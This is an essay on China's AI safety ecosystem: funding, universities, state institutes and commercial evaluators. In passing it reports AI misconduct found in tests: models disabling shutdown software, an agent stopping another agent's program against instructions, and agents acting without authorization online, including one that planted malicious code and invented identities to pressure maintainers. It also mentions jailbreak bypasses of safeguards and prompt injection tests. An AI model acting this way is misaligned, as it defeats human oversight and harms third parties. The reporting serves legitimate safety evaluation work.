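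BAAI shows that a nonprofit can do serious AI research in Beijing. But it had government backing from the start, so its founders got political support and funding together, and it builds models itself. Its history therefore can't show what would happen to a group that had funding but no government backing.

These rules allow the state to fund independent safety research, but they favor people who already have a post, a title and a track record. In the West, a new group can get a private grant for a year or two of work, then use the results to persuade the next donor. Chinese founders have no equivalent, so they have to start with savings or paying customers.

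### The Western comparison

In six months of 2026, donors committed about $71 million (roughly 500 million yuan) to METR, a single organization in a narrow field. That equals about 3.5% of everything Chinese donors gave to scientific research in 2023.

The largest Western funder is Coefficient Giving, which distributes much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In early 2025, under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it offered about $40 million in a single call for technical AI safety research. Donors to American science more generally also have new intermediaries, such as Renaissance Philanthropy, which brought in more than $200 million in its first year, according to ChinaTalk's *Can donors save science?* Little of that money is for AI safety, but it shows how many American donors are willing to try unusual ways of funding research.

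Money for election campaigns should stay out of the comparison. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that political action committees favoring AI safety had become a major funding force in the American midterm elections. Their opponents at Leading the Future had started with more than $100 million. None of this money would fund a laboratory. China has no such elections, so it would be misleading to count the absence of these committees as part of its funding gap.

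Even without the political money, the gap is between tens of millions of dollars and almost nothing. Chinese salaries and computing costs might be lower, but they would have to be implausibly low to make up the difference.

### Foreign grants and the risks of taking them

Western donors could in theory fund Chinese groups. The amount they give is hard to establish because nobody seems to have published a total, or even a useful list of amounts, for grants to safety work inside mainland China.

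What funders and career advisers call "China-related" safety work is often done by people outside China. ChinaTalk, for instance, sought donations on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, to improve its reporting on AI safety and US-China competition (*Support for deep coverage of China and AI*). Those donations pay for explaining China to foreigners, which may be a good use of money. Coefficient Giving has shown more direct interest. It was hiring grantmakers with a China background, according to a job notice in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* from May 2026. That suggests it expects to make more grants connected with China, though not necessarily to organizations there.

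The Overseas NGO Law restricts how such money can enter the country, but the political risk would remain even if the paperwork were easy. In September 2026, after several American AI leaders called for slower development of the most advanced systems, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). To a suspicious official, a Beijing group paid by Americans to publish evidence that Chinese models are dangerous would look like part of the same campaign. Some people in the Western field also worry that a large foreign effort to create Chinese safety groups would look like an influence operation and discredit the researchers it was supposed to help.

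Both governments have since made the subject more acceptable by agreeing, at their summit that month, to hold talks on the risks and benefits of superintelligence and to open a channel for reporting incidents. But official talks don't protect a private group with a foreign grant, and they might make officials more eager to control who speaks about the subject.

American donors face suspicion at home. In 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy think tank, published a report that alleged foreign influence on the American debate over AI and cited four inquiries by House committees. Its examples from Chinese state media concern electricity prices and data centers, which have little to do with safety research. But a foundation that sent $1 million to model testers in Beijing could easily be accused of helping a rival improve its models. The accusation would have merit for some of the work,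 since research that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful.

The source of the money might also put off Chinese researchers. Much early Western safety funding came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how charitable money can do the most good. A 2023 forum post, *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, called effective altruism a toxic brand in China and advised the field to dissociate itself from it. That is one writer's impression, but the problem would be easy to avoid, because funders can give grants without promoting the movement.

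### What a young researcher gives up

For someone finishing a doctorate in machine learning in Beijing who wants to work on frontier risks, a university post offers students, access to public grants and a recognized title. Such work is also becoming more normal. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a 2025 interview with Concordia AI's Brian Tse, describes a growing number of safety researchers at Chinese universities and institutions. Of the 28 key research groups that Concordia AI counted in 2026, 20 were at universities. The disadvantages are the same ones academics face elsewhere. A new lecturer often has about six years to win grants and publish enough to keep the job, so a long, risky project with no obvious journal is a poor choice.

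A company job pays much better and comes with computing power. In the 2023 post, the writer recalled graduate salaries of $100,000 or more. Ten researchers at that rate would use up the $1 million grant in the earlier example in one year, leaving nothing for computing power. The writer also suggested that the best way to give the field high status was to overpay researchers and let them tell their friends, but admitted a possible bias, having worked only at smaller companies. Overpaying researchers would directly test the money view, because better pay should attract people if low pay is what keeps them away.

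But pay is only part of what a graduate may give up by taking an independent job. Universities, state institutes and some large firms can help a graduate obtain a Beijing *hukou*, the household registration that affects access to public schools, housing and car licenses. A new group with ten staff could rarely offer one, and it couldn't easily provide the professional titles that count in later grant applications. Donors can't buy these benefits, which matter a great deal to a 28-year-old who is thinking about children.

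The shortage of other employers also discourages candidates. A researcher who leaves METR can apply to Redwood Research, Apollo Research, FAR.AI or a developer's safety team, where people will understand what the previous job involved. In Beijing, Concordia AI is almost the only comparable employer. A two-year grant to one new group would create ten jobs, but the staff would have few comparable jobs to move to afterwards, so a cautious candidate might refuse even a generous salary. Solving this would take several groups and a promise of perhaps five or ten years of funding.

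*China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the British career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists technical safety research, policy advice inside an AI company, think-tank research, and translation as promising paths. All of these exist in China in some form, but mostly within institutions. On his 2026 visit, Labenz also found that the people doing safety work were on institutional career tracks. One professor, who had published extensively on AI safety, told him that colleagues didn't read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about the loss of control over AI, because it was "too political". Someone with that attitude might not want to work at an independent group at any salary.

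Senior scientists have also found that they can have influence without leaving their jobs. The Carnegie Endowment traces CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, who gained standing partly through international meetings and statements. This route was safer for them than founding nonprofits, as people with such concerns often did in the West, and it was probably more persuasive to officials.

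### Are donors poor, afraid or uninterested?

Money is the immediate obstacle. A group that can't offer several years of pay won't recruit people, even if it is legally registered. It is unclear why nobody funds such groups. If political risk deters funders, the argument about money becomes a version of the argument about legal limits.

Politics is clearly a large part of why foreign donors hesitate to fund AI safety organizations in China. They fund this kind of work generously at home, and both governments have given them reasons to be cautious about China.

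Fear explains less about Chinese donors. A rich entrepreneur who cared about frontier risks but was nervous about independent groups could respectably give to a university instead. If there were many such people, some should be known for funding safety professorships or laboratories, but none seems to be. Private gifts may have gone unannounced, but it seems more likely that few wealthy Chinese people think the problem needs their money.

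The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many people in China see warnings of an AI catastrophe as remote and distinctly Western, and expect the state to deal with a rogue system by shutting it down and arresting those responsible. People who trust the government to do that have little reason to pay for a private watchdog. Chinese philanthropy is also young, which may add to the problem. Corvino dates the modern sector's expansion to the period after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and donors who learned to give through disaster relief may not think of speculative research as charity.

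Attitudes like these can change quickly when leaders change theirs. In 2021, after Xi Jinping called for "common prosperity", Tencent and Alibaba each pledged 100 billion yuan to social programs. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan 2026) argues that Chinese policymakers came to see climate change as a serious problem, apart from their interest in energy security, and that AI safety likewise needs to become a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. Xi had already moved some way in that direction by July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference that safeguards against loss of control must improve more rapidly.

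A signal of that kind makes it safer to give to AI safety, but it doesn't necessarily help independent groups. A company that wanted to please Beijing could endow a laboratory at Tsinghua or support a state institute, and would get more credit for it. Independent groups need a rarer kind of donor, someone Chinese, rich and patient who wants to fund a group that might embarrass a national champion. If such a person offered ten researchers 7 million yuan a year for five years and officials left them alone, that would be strong evidence that money had been the tighter limit, but nobody is publicly known to have tried this.

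## The case that universities and state institutes can do the work

A rich Chinese donor who did worry about AI could reasonably ask what ten researchers in a rented office would add. Tsinghua University, Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already study frontier risks, with more equipment and easier access to officials. People who take this view think it is a mistake to look for a Chinese METR. They argue that nonprofits built the Western field because hardly anyone else wanted the job, while in China professors and state-backed laboratories took it on, so the work is being done without independent nonprofits.

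As a description of research, this is largely right. It is less convincing about testing, where timing and access matter as much as skill.

### How much research there is

The best figures come from Concordia AI, which released the 2026 edition of its report on AI safety in China on July 14. It counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Of the 28 key research groups it identified, 20 were at universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten, according to EconoTimes. In the spring 2024 edition, Concordia AI counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month and 11 key groups.

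These counts depend on how Concordia AI defines frontier safety. Its 2024 examples included research on making a model forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and testing models for "power-seeking". EconoTimes doesn't give the definition used for the 2026 count, and a broader definition would raise the count even without more research.

The recent comparison also covers only two months, so the 58% rise is a poor guide to the growth rate. If papers appeared at random, a gap of 21 between these months would be a little over twice the typical chance difference. But researchers hurry to finish papers before conference deadlines, which makes large gaps between months more likely. The comparison with 2024 is more reliable because it starts from a six-month average, and the April figure is nearly four times that average.

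The work is also fairly spread out. Nine in ten papers have no author at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so the field would survive if that laboratory changed direction. Universities have an advantage over small nonprofits because professors' salaries don't depend on next year's donations.

### What the state-backed bodies do

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most important of the state-backed bodies. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, wrote that it mainly aimed to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs. Safety wasn't its stated focus, but it already ran OpenCompass, a widely used model evaluation platform that includes some safety tests.

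Its safety work has since become more formal. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that in July 2025 the laboratory, working with Concordia AI, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework alongside results from its own tests. The framework's thresholds are red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for concrete threat scenarios that could lead to them.

An assessor places a model in a zone by considering where it will run, who or what might cause harm, and which of its capabilities would make the harm possible. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with continuous monitoring, while one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards. A model that can write working attack code might therefore be green as a chatbot on a closed office network and yellow as an agent with open internet access.

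*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report that the laboratory last updated in February, puts this into effect. It assesses five areas of risk, including cyber offense and persuasion, and revises the earlier assessment because models had become more capable and more people were running them as agents. The report is public and describes the same sort of work that METR and Apollo Research do.

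Beijing has its own body, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by Zeng Yi. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) wrote in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it functions like an AI safety institute for the Beijing municipality, which describes its role but doesn't settle its legal form. The institute has tested more than twenty leading models and reported weaknesses in areas including biology, chemistry, manipulation, self-replication and loss of human control.

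CnAISDA is harder to compare with anything in the West. Its founders launched it in February 2025 at an AI summit in Paris, as a network of existing institutions. Its members include universities such as Tsinghua, government-backed centers such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and research groups under the industry ministry. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had apparently been bidding to become the national institute, and forming a network meant the government didn't have to choose among them. CnAISDA's listed phone number and address are at Tsinghua.

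Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA mainly represented China in talks abroad and advised the government. They found few signs that it would test models itself, as the British and American institutes do. Some of its members did run tests, though the quality and nature of those tests were sometimes unclear.

That finding dates from June 2025 and may be out of date, but CnAISDA's next visible activities fit it, because they were useful but did not involve testing models. In July 2025, it hosted the first plenary session on safety at the World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Chinese developers also renewed a set of voluntary safety commitments under its name, although DeepSeek was absent, according to AI Frontiers.

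The state appears to be adding testing capacity, whether or not CnAISDA is involved. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun building a benchmark for AI models. The concerns behind it include data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These are ordinary product problems rather than the severe harms that METR or the Shanghai framework addresses.

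### Tsinghua and Fudan

Tsinghua's College of AI has made the most deliberate attempt to imitate Western safety organizations. It modeled the hub that Labenz saw launched in July 2026 on Constellation and LISA. The hub could ease one of the career problems that discourage young Chinese researchers, since students could meet people who do safety work for a living and perhaps find a second job after their first grant ran out. But Constellation and LISA serve a field that already has independent employers, while Tsinghua's graduates would mostly move on to other universities, state institutes or developers.

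The college's head, Andrew Yao, shows how freely a senior professor can speak. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he warned that if people did nothing about advanced AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Few people at Western nonprofits put it more strongly. But Yao also has a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping, and a lecturer on a six-year contract could not safely assume the same freedom.

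Fudan University in Shanghai has done some of the most relevant testing. In January 2026, Ma, Wang and colleagues examined Chinese and American products together, including two image generators, in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL*.

Building tests of AI agents by hand is expensive. Researchers can instead ask a language model to simulate the computer system that an agent is working in, but the model makes logical mistakes, such as showing the agent a file that the agent has just deleted. *AutoControl Arena* (Li, Lu et al., 2026) uses ordinary code to keep track of the facts and a language model for the parts that need improvisation. A small university team could then run many more scenarios and still get reliable results.

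A lab with ties to Fudan has also tested for loss of control directly. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a Shanghai AI safety lab that tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic building blocks of losing human control were already present and measurable. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, doesn't name the lab or describe its tests, and nothing clearly connects it to the two Fudan projects above. The finding is fairly modest, because a model can have the separate skills needed to escape control without being able to combine them or being inclined to try.

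The lab's legal form is unconfirmed. If it belongs to Fudan, it is another university group doing this work. If it is a separately registered nonprofit that chooses its own research, it might be closer to a Chinese METR than any of the better-known organizations, and the legal explanation for the absence of such nonprofits would look weaker.

### Testing after the decision

University researchers can do serious work on open-weight models without anyone's permission, but they tend to finish late. In July, Jiqizhixin's *Can AI Loss of Control Be Observed in Advance?* (2026) credited a Tsinghua team with a framework for predicting loss of control from a model's behavior. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), which appeared in November and is probably the same project, covers 13 models. The researchers also ran three of them with step-by-step reasoning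 turned off to see whether reasoning changes the risk and whether the effect depends on a model's size. They added a small, older model from Alibaba's Qwen series to check their assumption that the warning signs emerge mainly in highly capable models.

This design is sensible, and it covered a broad range of models from five Chinese developers as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the newest DeepSeek model tested was V3.2, and CAISI (2026), the American government's center for testing AI, had already evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. The delay hardly matters for learning whether reasoning makes models more dangerous, but the results come months too late to help anyone decide whether to release a model. METR, by contrast, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

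Late results are a bigger problem with open-weight models. If a tester finds a serious flaw in a closed model, the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have already downloaded. The openness of Chinese models makes them convenient for professors to study, but it also makes testing before release more valuable.

There is little public evidence that the growing literature has changed what companies do before a launch. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports that the firm could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and that only nine had one at or before launch. Chinese researchers wrote about six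 times that many safety papers in a single month.

The comparison is a little unfair. The total averages about 95 models per company, so many were presumably minor variants that nobody would expect to have a full report, and companies may have tested others privately. Still, the figures show why a count of papers can't replace a count of tests. Concordia AI could reasonably count a paper that proposes a new defense, surveys other people's methods or introduces a benchmark, even if nobody has examined the next model that DeepSeek or Alibaba plans to release.

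### Getting inside

A university needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, just as METR does. Chinese rules let companies decide whether to give it. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. They also describe a role for outside bodies and researchers in testing open models. China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic has advocated.

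Developers may become more willing to share their models with outside researchers. In October 2026 ByteDance announced a new department for alignment and preparedness. Its job descriptions, as reported in Xinzhiyuan's *No Hiding It Now!* (2026), include promoting professional third-party testing and working with universities and research institutions on frontier safety. This suggests that ByteDance sees universities as partners, though it doesn't commit the company to sharing a model.

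University researchers will probably need developers' consent more often. Thorbecke notes that Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. If other Chinese developers do the same with their best systems, university researchers will lose much of their advantage, because they will be able to run only weaker models on their own computers. They will then depend on the companies' goodwill about as much as American evaluators do, and few of them have METR's experience negotiating for access.

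A joint center is one way to get that goodwill. Huazhong University of Science and Technology, in Wuhan, signed an agreement with Alibaba in November 2026 to set one up for AI security. TMTPost's *Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba Set Up an AI Frontier Safety Research Center* lists nine initial projects, on topics such as attacks on large models and the security of agents. The academics may well learn things about Alibaba's systems that no outsider could. But they will also have a reason not to upset Alibaba, and the terms of the agreement would probably determine who heard about any alarming findings.

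### Naming a company

Several Chinese institutions have published bad news about Chinese companies. Fudan's January report named Alibaba's Qwen3-VL in its title, and the loss-of-control framework named every model it tested. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further. DIGITIMES reported in 2025 that one of the lab's studies had singled out two DeepSeek models in a warning that AI systems might copy their own code to other machines without human oversight. DeepSeek was by then a source of national pride, so the study is good evidence that a state-backed body can name a prominent company.

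Not all state bodies follow this practice. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT has found high risks in Chinese models but anonymizes most of the results it reports. Anonymity may persuade nervous companies to take part, and a regulator who knows which model is which can still use the results, but they are nearly useless to a hospital choosing between two models.

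The models in the named examples were also already public. A professor who downloads a model and finds a flaw has no obligation to the developer. It would be harder for a university that had tested an unreleased model under an agreement to announce before the launch that the model was dangerous. No Chinese institution is publicly known to have done so. METR might not be able to do it either, since it has sometimes needed a developer's approval before publishing.

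### Who appoints them, who pays, and who builds models

University presidents in China are generally Communist Party officials, as Singer and colleagues point out, and research priorities follow national objectives. The government also supplies most of the research money. Even if no official reads each paper before publication, a president who answers to the party can make life difficult for a group whose findings embarrass the country, and most professors would know this without a warning.

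It is less clear how officials choose the heads of the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing institute. A government-backed laboratory is unlikely to get a director the government opposes, but that would be true in most countries.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the more unusual conflict of interest that Triolo pointed out, because it both builds and tests frontier models. Zhou Bowen directs the laboratory and co-wrote its risk report, which assesses other developers' models. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, Zhou also chairs the AI safety group of TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. The group's vice-chairs come from CAICT, from a research institute of the police ministry, and from two other security bodies. The group works on standards that the laboratory and the developers it assesses may all have to meet.

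Supporters of the present system could reply that this is why it works. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou called for China to anticipate frontier risks and to explore having countries recognize each other's test results. METR can testify to legislators, but it doesn't chair the committee. For a Chinese scientist who mainly wants to make companies behave more safely, working alongside regulators is probably more useful than independence.

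The conflict of interest is harder to defend for individual findings. When the laboratory criticized DeepSeek's models, it was criticizing a competitor. The criticism may have been entirely fair, but a reader can't tell whether the laboratory would publish the same result about its own model as quickly, and DeepSeek would have grounds to complain. Moving the testing to a body that builds no models would solve this. Beijing could do that without allowing any new nonprofits, for example by assigning it to a university group that has no joint center with a developer.

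### Safety institutes elsewhere

Government institutes in other countries aren't independent of the state either, and few people dismiss their work for that reason. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has published findings that were somewhat embarrassing for the institute itself and embarrassing for two of the world's leading developers.

*British AI Safety Body Reveals That Anthropic and OpenAI Models Lost Control in Safety Tests* (Lü Qian, 2026) describes a British institute's 122 cybersecurity tests. In 10 of them, AI agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The institute attributed 17 of the 19 incidents to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst incident, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented several online identities to press the project's maintainers into accepting it. A human reviewer spotted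 the code and rejected it. The institute acknowledged that it had contributed to the incidents by deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' safety filters.

A government tester can be candid, but neither the British nor the American example shows one embarrassing its own country's leading company. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, so the British government had less to lose by naming them than it would have if they were British. CAISI's published evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro put the Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier, which gave the US government little reason for embarrassment. The Shanghai laboratory's warning about DeepSeek is arguably more impressive on this narrow point, even allowing for the rivalry between them.

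The better argument for independent groups is that governments change their minds, as the American government already has. Singer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the American institute's future was uncertain after the government had renamed it, and that the administration was putting opportunity ahead of safety. METR, Redwood Research and FAR.AI didn't need the administration's approval to carry on, so a good part of the country's testing would have continued even if the government had closed its institute.

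Chinese officials currently take loss of control seriously, and the national AI safety framework they released in September 2026 explicitly covers it, but their view may change. A major state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. If that became the official view again, it would affect university grants, the ministry's research groups and the Shanghai laboratory at about the same time. The researchers would probably keep their jobs, but many would find it sensible to study something else.

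## The case that paying customers will produce private evaluators

A testing company can register as a business and live on fees, which avoids both the legal obstacle of finding a sponsor and the financial obstacle of finding donors. It also doesn't need officials to care about loss of control, as long as customers keep paying for tests. Supporters of the commercial view can also point to November 2026, when outside testers examined models from both Tencent and DeepSeek for severe risks.

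China has a market for AI safety services, but most of the known demand is for help with the government's content rules. It is much less clear that anyone will regularly pay for tests of frontier risks.

### Two tests in November

Tencent launched Hy4 on November 4 and promised to release the model's weights and system card within days (Tencent, 2026). According to Thorbecke, the 81-page card made Tencent the first major Chinese AI company to include independent third-party evaluations of frontier risks. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, tested Hy4 before its release. Tencent could therefore still have held back the weights if the firms had found something alarming.

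Neither Thorbecke nor Stan reports what the two firms found, how much access they had or who paid them. A system card is the developer's own document, so Tencent probably had the final say over how the card presented the results. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports Tencent's claim that it limited the model's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content. That claim particularly needed an outside check, because someone who can find a weakness to repair it has much of the skill needed to exploit it. Only a test of the finished model can show whether the restriction worked.

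The terms of DeepSeek's test are clearer. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, which designed the tests itself. Concordia compared the August version of V4 Pro with the April version and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI. V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The model could help a user find and exploit software weaknesses, but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might help a user with practical laboratory problems.

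V4 Pro's safeguards were its weak point. When Concordia AI tried to bypass them with prompts adapted to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Extra guardrails improved the model's resistance by 18 to 47 points, but anyone who downloads the weights can run it without them. FAR.AI had also found the model's safeguards brittle in an earlier test.

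The assessment came out in late November, about three months after the version it covered, too late to affect the release. Concordia AI also had only black-box access, whereas an attacker can download an open-weight model and retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Concordia AI's summary doesn't mention any test of that kind.

A month earlier, Fangcun had tested another DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, without payment, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations, which Fangcun finished eight days after the model's release. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned that a shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In a longer task, it stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, although it had been instructed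 not to interfere.

Fangcun's 39% is very close to the 40% that Concordia AI reported for V4 Pro without guardrails. The models and tests were different, so the closeness is partly luck, but paying doesn't seem to have gotten DeepSeek a more favorable result.

Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek, but it wasn't necessarily independent of the industry. It tested Tencent's Hy4 for the model's release on November 4, so it was probably working with Tencent at about the time it published its findings on DeepSeek, a competitor. Tencent was also reportedly backing DeepSeek's latest funding round, so it's unclear which result Tencent would have preferred. In a market with so few large developers, an experienced evaluator will soon have worked with a competitor of almost any company it tests.

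### Who else sells testing

Fangcun describes itself as an independent third-party organization whose core members come from Tsinghua University. If other researchers follow them, universities could supply the founders for private evaluators funded by paying customers.

Older firms offer a wider range of services. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a March 2026 article by Nick Corvino, describes RealAI as selling adversarial testing, content filtering and monitoring after launch. RealAI also often publishes good safety research, and its services extend to loss-of-control scenarios. BotSmart helps with government paperwork, tests models' "ideological alignment" and sells an AI pen. Other income could help these companies turn down a bad client, but it also means they could survive without building a serious business in frontier testing. They wouldn't tell Corvino how many customers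 they had.

Baidu, ByteDance and the games and internet company NetEase also sell safety services, often as extensions of their cybersecurity products. Z.ai says it uses NetEase's services to assess dangerous capabilities before deployment. So Tencent wasn't the first Chinese developer to use an outside evaluator for such tests, although it seems to have published more about them. Baidu and ByteDance build leading models themselves, so a competitor would have reason to hesitate before giving either of them early access to its models.

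Some firms that sell AI testing also help write safety standards. A translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, lists RealAI and DeepSeek among the contributors to a Chinese safety standard for generative AI. Consulting testing firms is reasonable because they know a lot about what can go wrong, but they gain if a standard calls for more of what they sell.

### Which benchmarks survive

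Some groups publish benchmarks that compare many models instead of testing one model for a client. In mid-2025 Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, checked whether three Chinese organizations had kept their safety benchmarks up to date. *Abandoned?*, published in his ChinAI newsletter, reports that only CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, had done so regularly.

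SuperCLUE, the only private group of the three, launched its safety benchmark in September 2023 and last added models to it in January 2024, though it updated its other benchmarks about once a week in the meantime. This counts against the commercial view, because a private group would presumably keep updating the rankings that people wanted. SuperCLUE published a separate security benchmark in December 2024, which included tests of whether users could get around a model's safeguards, but it did so jointly with a research institute of the police ministry. Ding's review doesn't cover who owns SuperCLUE or whether the developers it ranks also pay it, and anyone relying on its rankings would want to know both.

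Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, since a state-backed benchmark lapsed too. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University released Flames, a Chinese-language test of whether models act on acceptable values, in November 2023. In mid-2025, the leaderboard on OpenCompass, the laboratory's evaluation platform, still showed Flames results from December 2023. OpenCompass itself has flourished, and Graylin and colleagues report that it now covers hundreds of benchmarks. It doesn't have to rely on sales, because the laboratory has government support.

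CAICT has released results every quarter, working with the AI Industry Alliance, which persuades companies to take part. The first version of its benchmark, from April 2024, included categories called "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". In late 2024 CAICT tested 16 models against attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read. The results for early 2025 covered only hallucination, and Ding concluded that the scope was shrinking.

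Ding later corrected this because it had left out a July 2025 test of 15 models for writing code. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated two of them high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable". All 15 came from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark. It isn't clear when CAICT will test for all three. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the first results of the year concerned AI agents that run on users' own devices, and the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark.

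Companies register for CAICT's tests and receive certificates. Because most published results are anonymous, a company can show customers its certificate if it does well and say nothing if it does badly, so customers mostly hear about good results.

### What customers pay for

Most known demand for safety services comes from the requirements of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, a company must file with the regulator. The filing must include a safety assessment of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, and the company's model must handle a large set of sensitive questions acceptably. Regulators want to be sure, for example, that the model won't call Taiwan an independent country or explain what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

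Corvino posed as a student startup and asked sellers on Taobao, China's largest shopping site, what they would charge to prepare a filing. Quotes for a generative AI service's filing ranged from 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). One seller promised to write the documents in 15 working days and to refund the whole fee if the regulator rejected them.

In principle, a small group could use this work to pay for frontier research. The ten researchers in the earlier example needed 3.5 million yuan a year, which 44 filings at the top price would cover. If one person can write a filing in 15 working days, those filings would occupy fewer than three people, leaving the other seven free to choose their own research. At the bottom price, the group would need 233 filings a year, more than all ten could write. So the plan works only if the group charges near the top price and finds a new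 client almost every week. The group would also depend on staying on good terms with the regulator.

ChinaTalk quotes a BotSmart white paper that puts China's AI safety market at 89 billion yuan in 2024 and 242 billion by 2028. There have been a little over 6,000 filings. Even if companies had paid vendors 80,000 yuan for each one, the total would be around 500 million yuan, or about 0.5% of BotSmart's figure for 2024 alone. Most of the 89 billion must come from something else, presumably ordinary cybersecurity. BotSmart also puts annual growth at 22.3%, but its own figures imply about 28%.

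Business customers are another source of demand, but they mainly want to know whether a product works. A hospital has good reason to pay for a test of how often a model makes things up. All 15 models in CAICT's hallucination test made things up more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. The hospital has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen, because the harm would fall mostly on other people.

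I think that is the most serious problem for the commercial view, and it isn't specific to China.

Whoever does the testing, the market will tend to supply too few tests for dangers to third parties. This is why donors pay for much of this work in the West.

Foreign sales might create some demand for private evaluators. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese developers earn little at home from text models and increasingly depend on customers abroad. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes third-party evaluation, and the risks it singles out closely match the five areas in Concordia AI's assessment. The European AI Office also chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organizations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence outside evaluators should have. Concordia AI may well hope to help Chinese developers satisfy European regulators. But the need for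 foreign sales explains DeepSeek's commission less well, since Graylin describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model.

Investors could also create demand for private evaluators. DeepSeek was raising money in the month before the assessment appeared, and other Chinese AI firms are listing or preparing to list shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. An outside report could reassure investors who worry that a scandal would ruin their investment. There is no sign yet that investors insist on one, and they may care much more about sales.

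Dong Ting of Tsinghua University is more optimistic about demand and argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that replicable third-party tests turn safety spending from a doubtful compliance cost into an investment with demonstrable value. This is plausible where buyers can see the benefit, such as fewer hallucinations. For frontier risks, somebody would first have to make developers bear more of the cost of an accident.

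### Safety as compliance

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Graylin found that leading Chinese developers generally treated safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. They considered the existing rules burdensome, and several said that US chip restrictions left them with less computing power for testing.

The tests of Hy4 and V4 Pro came four months later. Such tests are voluntary under Chinese standards, so Tencent and DeepSeek seem to have done more than required. They may also have been preparing for stricter rules, since officials announced plans in November for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI systems.

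If developers mainly want to comply, they will buy frontier tests when Beijing requires them. That would raise evaluators' income, but the market would depend on the same official priorities that the universities and state institutes depend on. Corvino doubted in March that regulators would create much demand for deeper tests, because they had focused on political and social content and had hardly reacted when leading Chinese models did badly on frontier-risk benchmarks. He thought AI agents might change this. If regulators held companies criminally liable for what their agents did, the companies would need evaluators who could find real faults.

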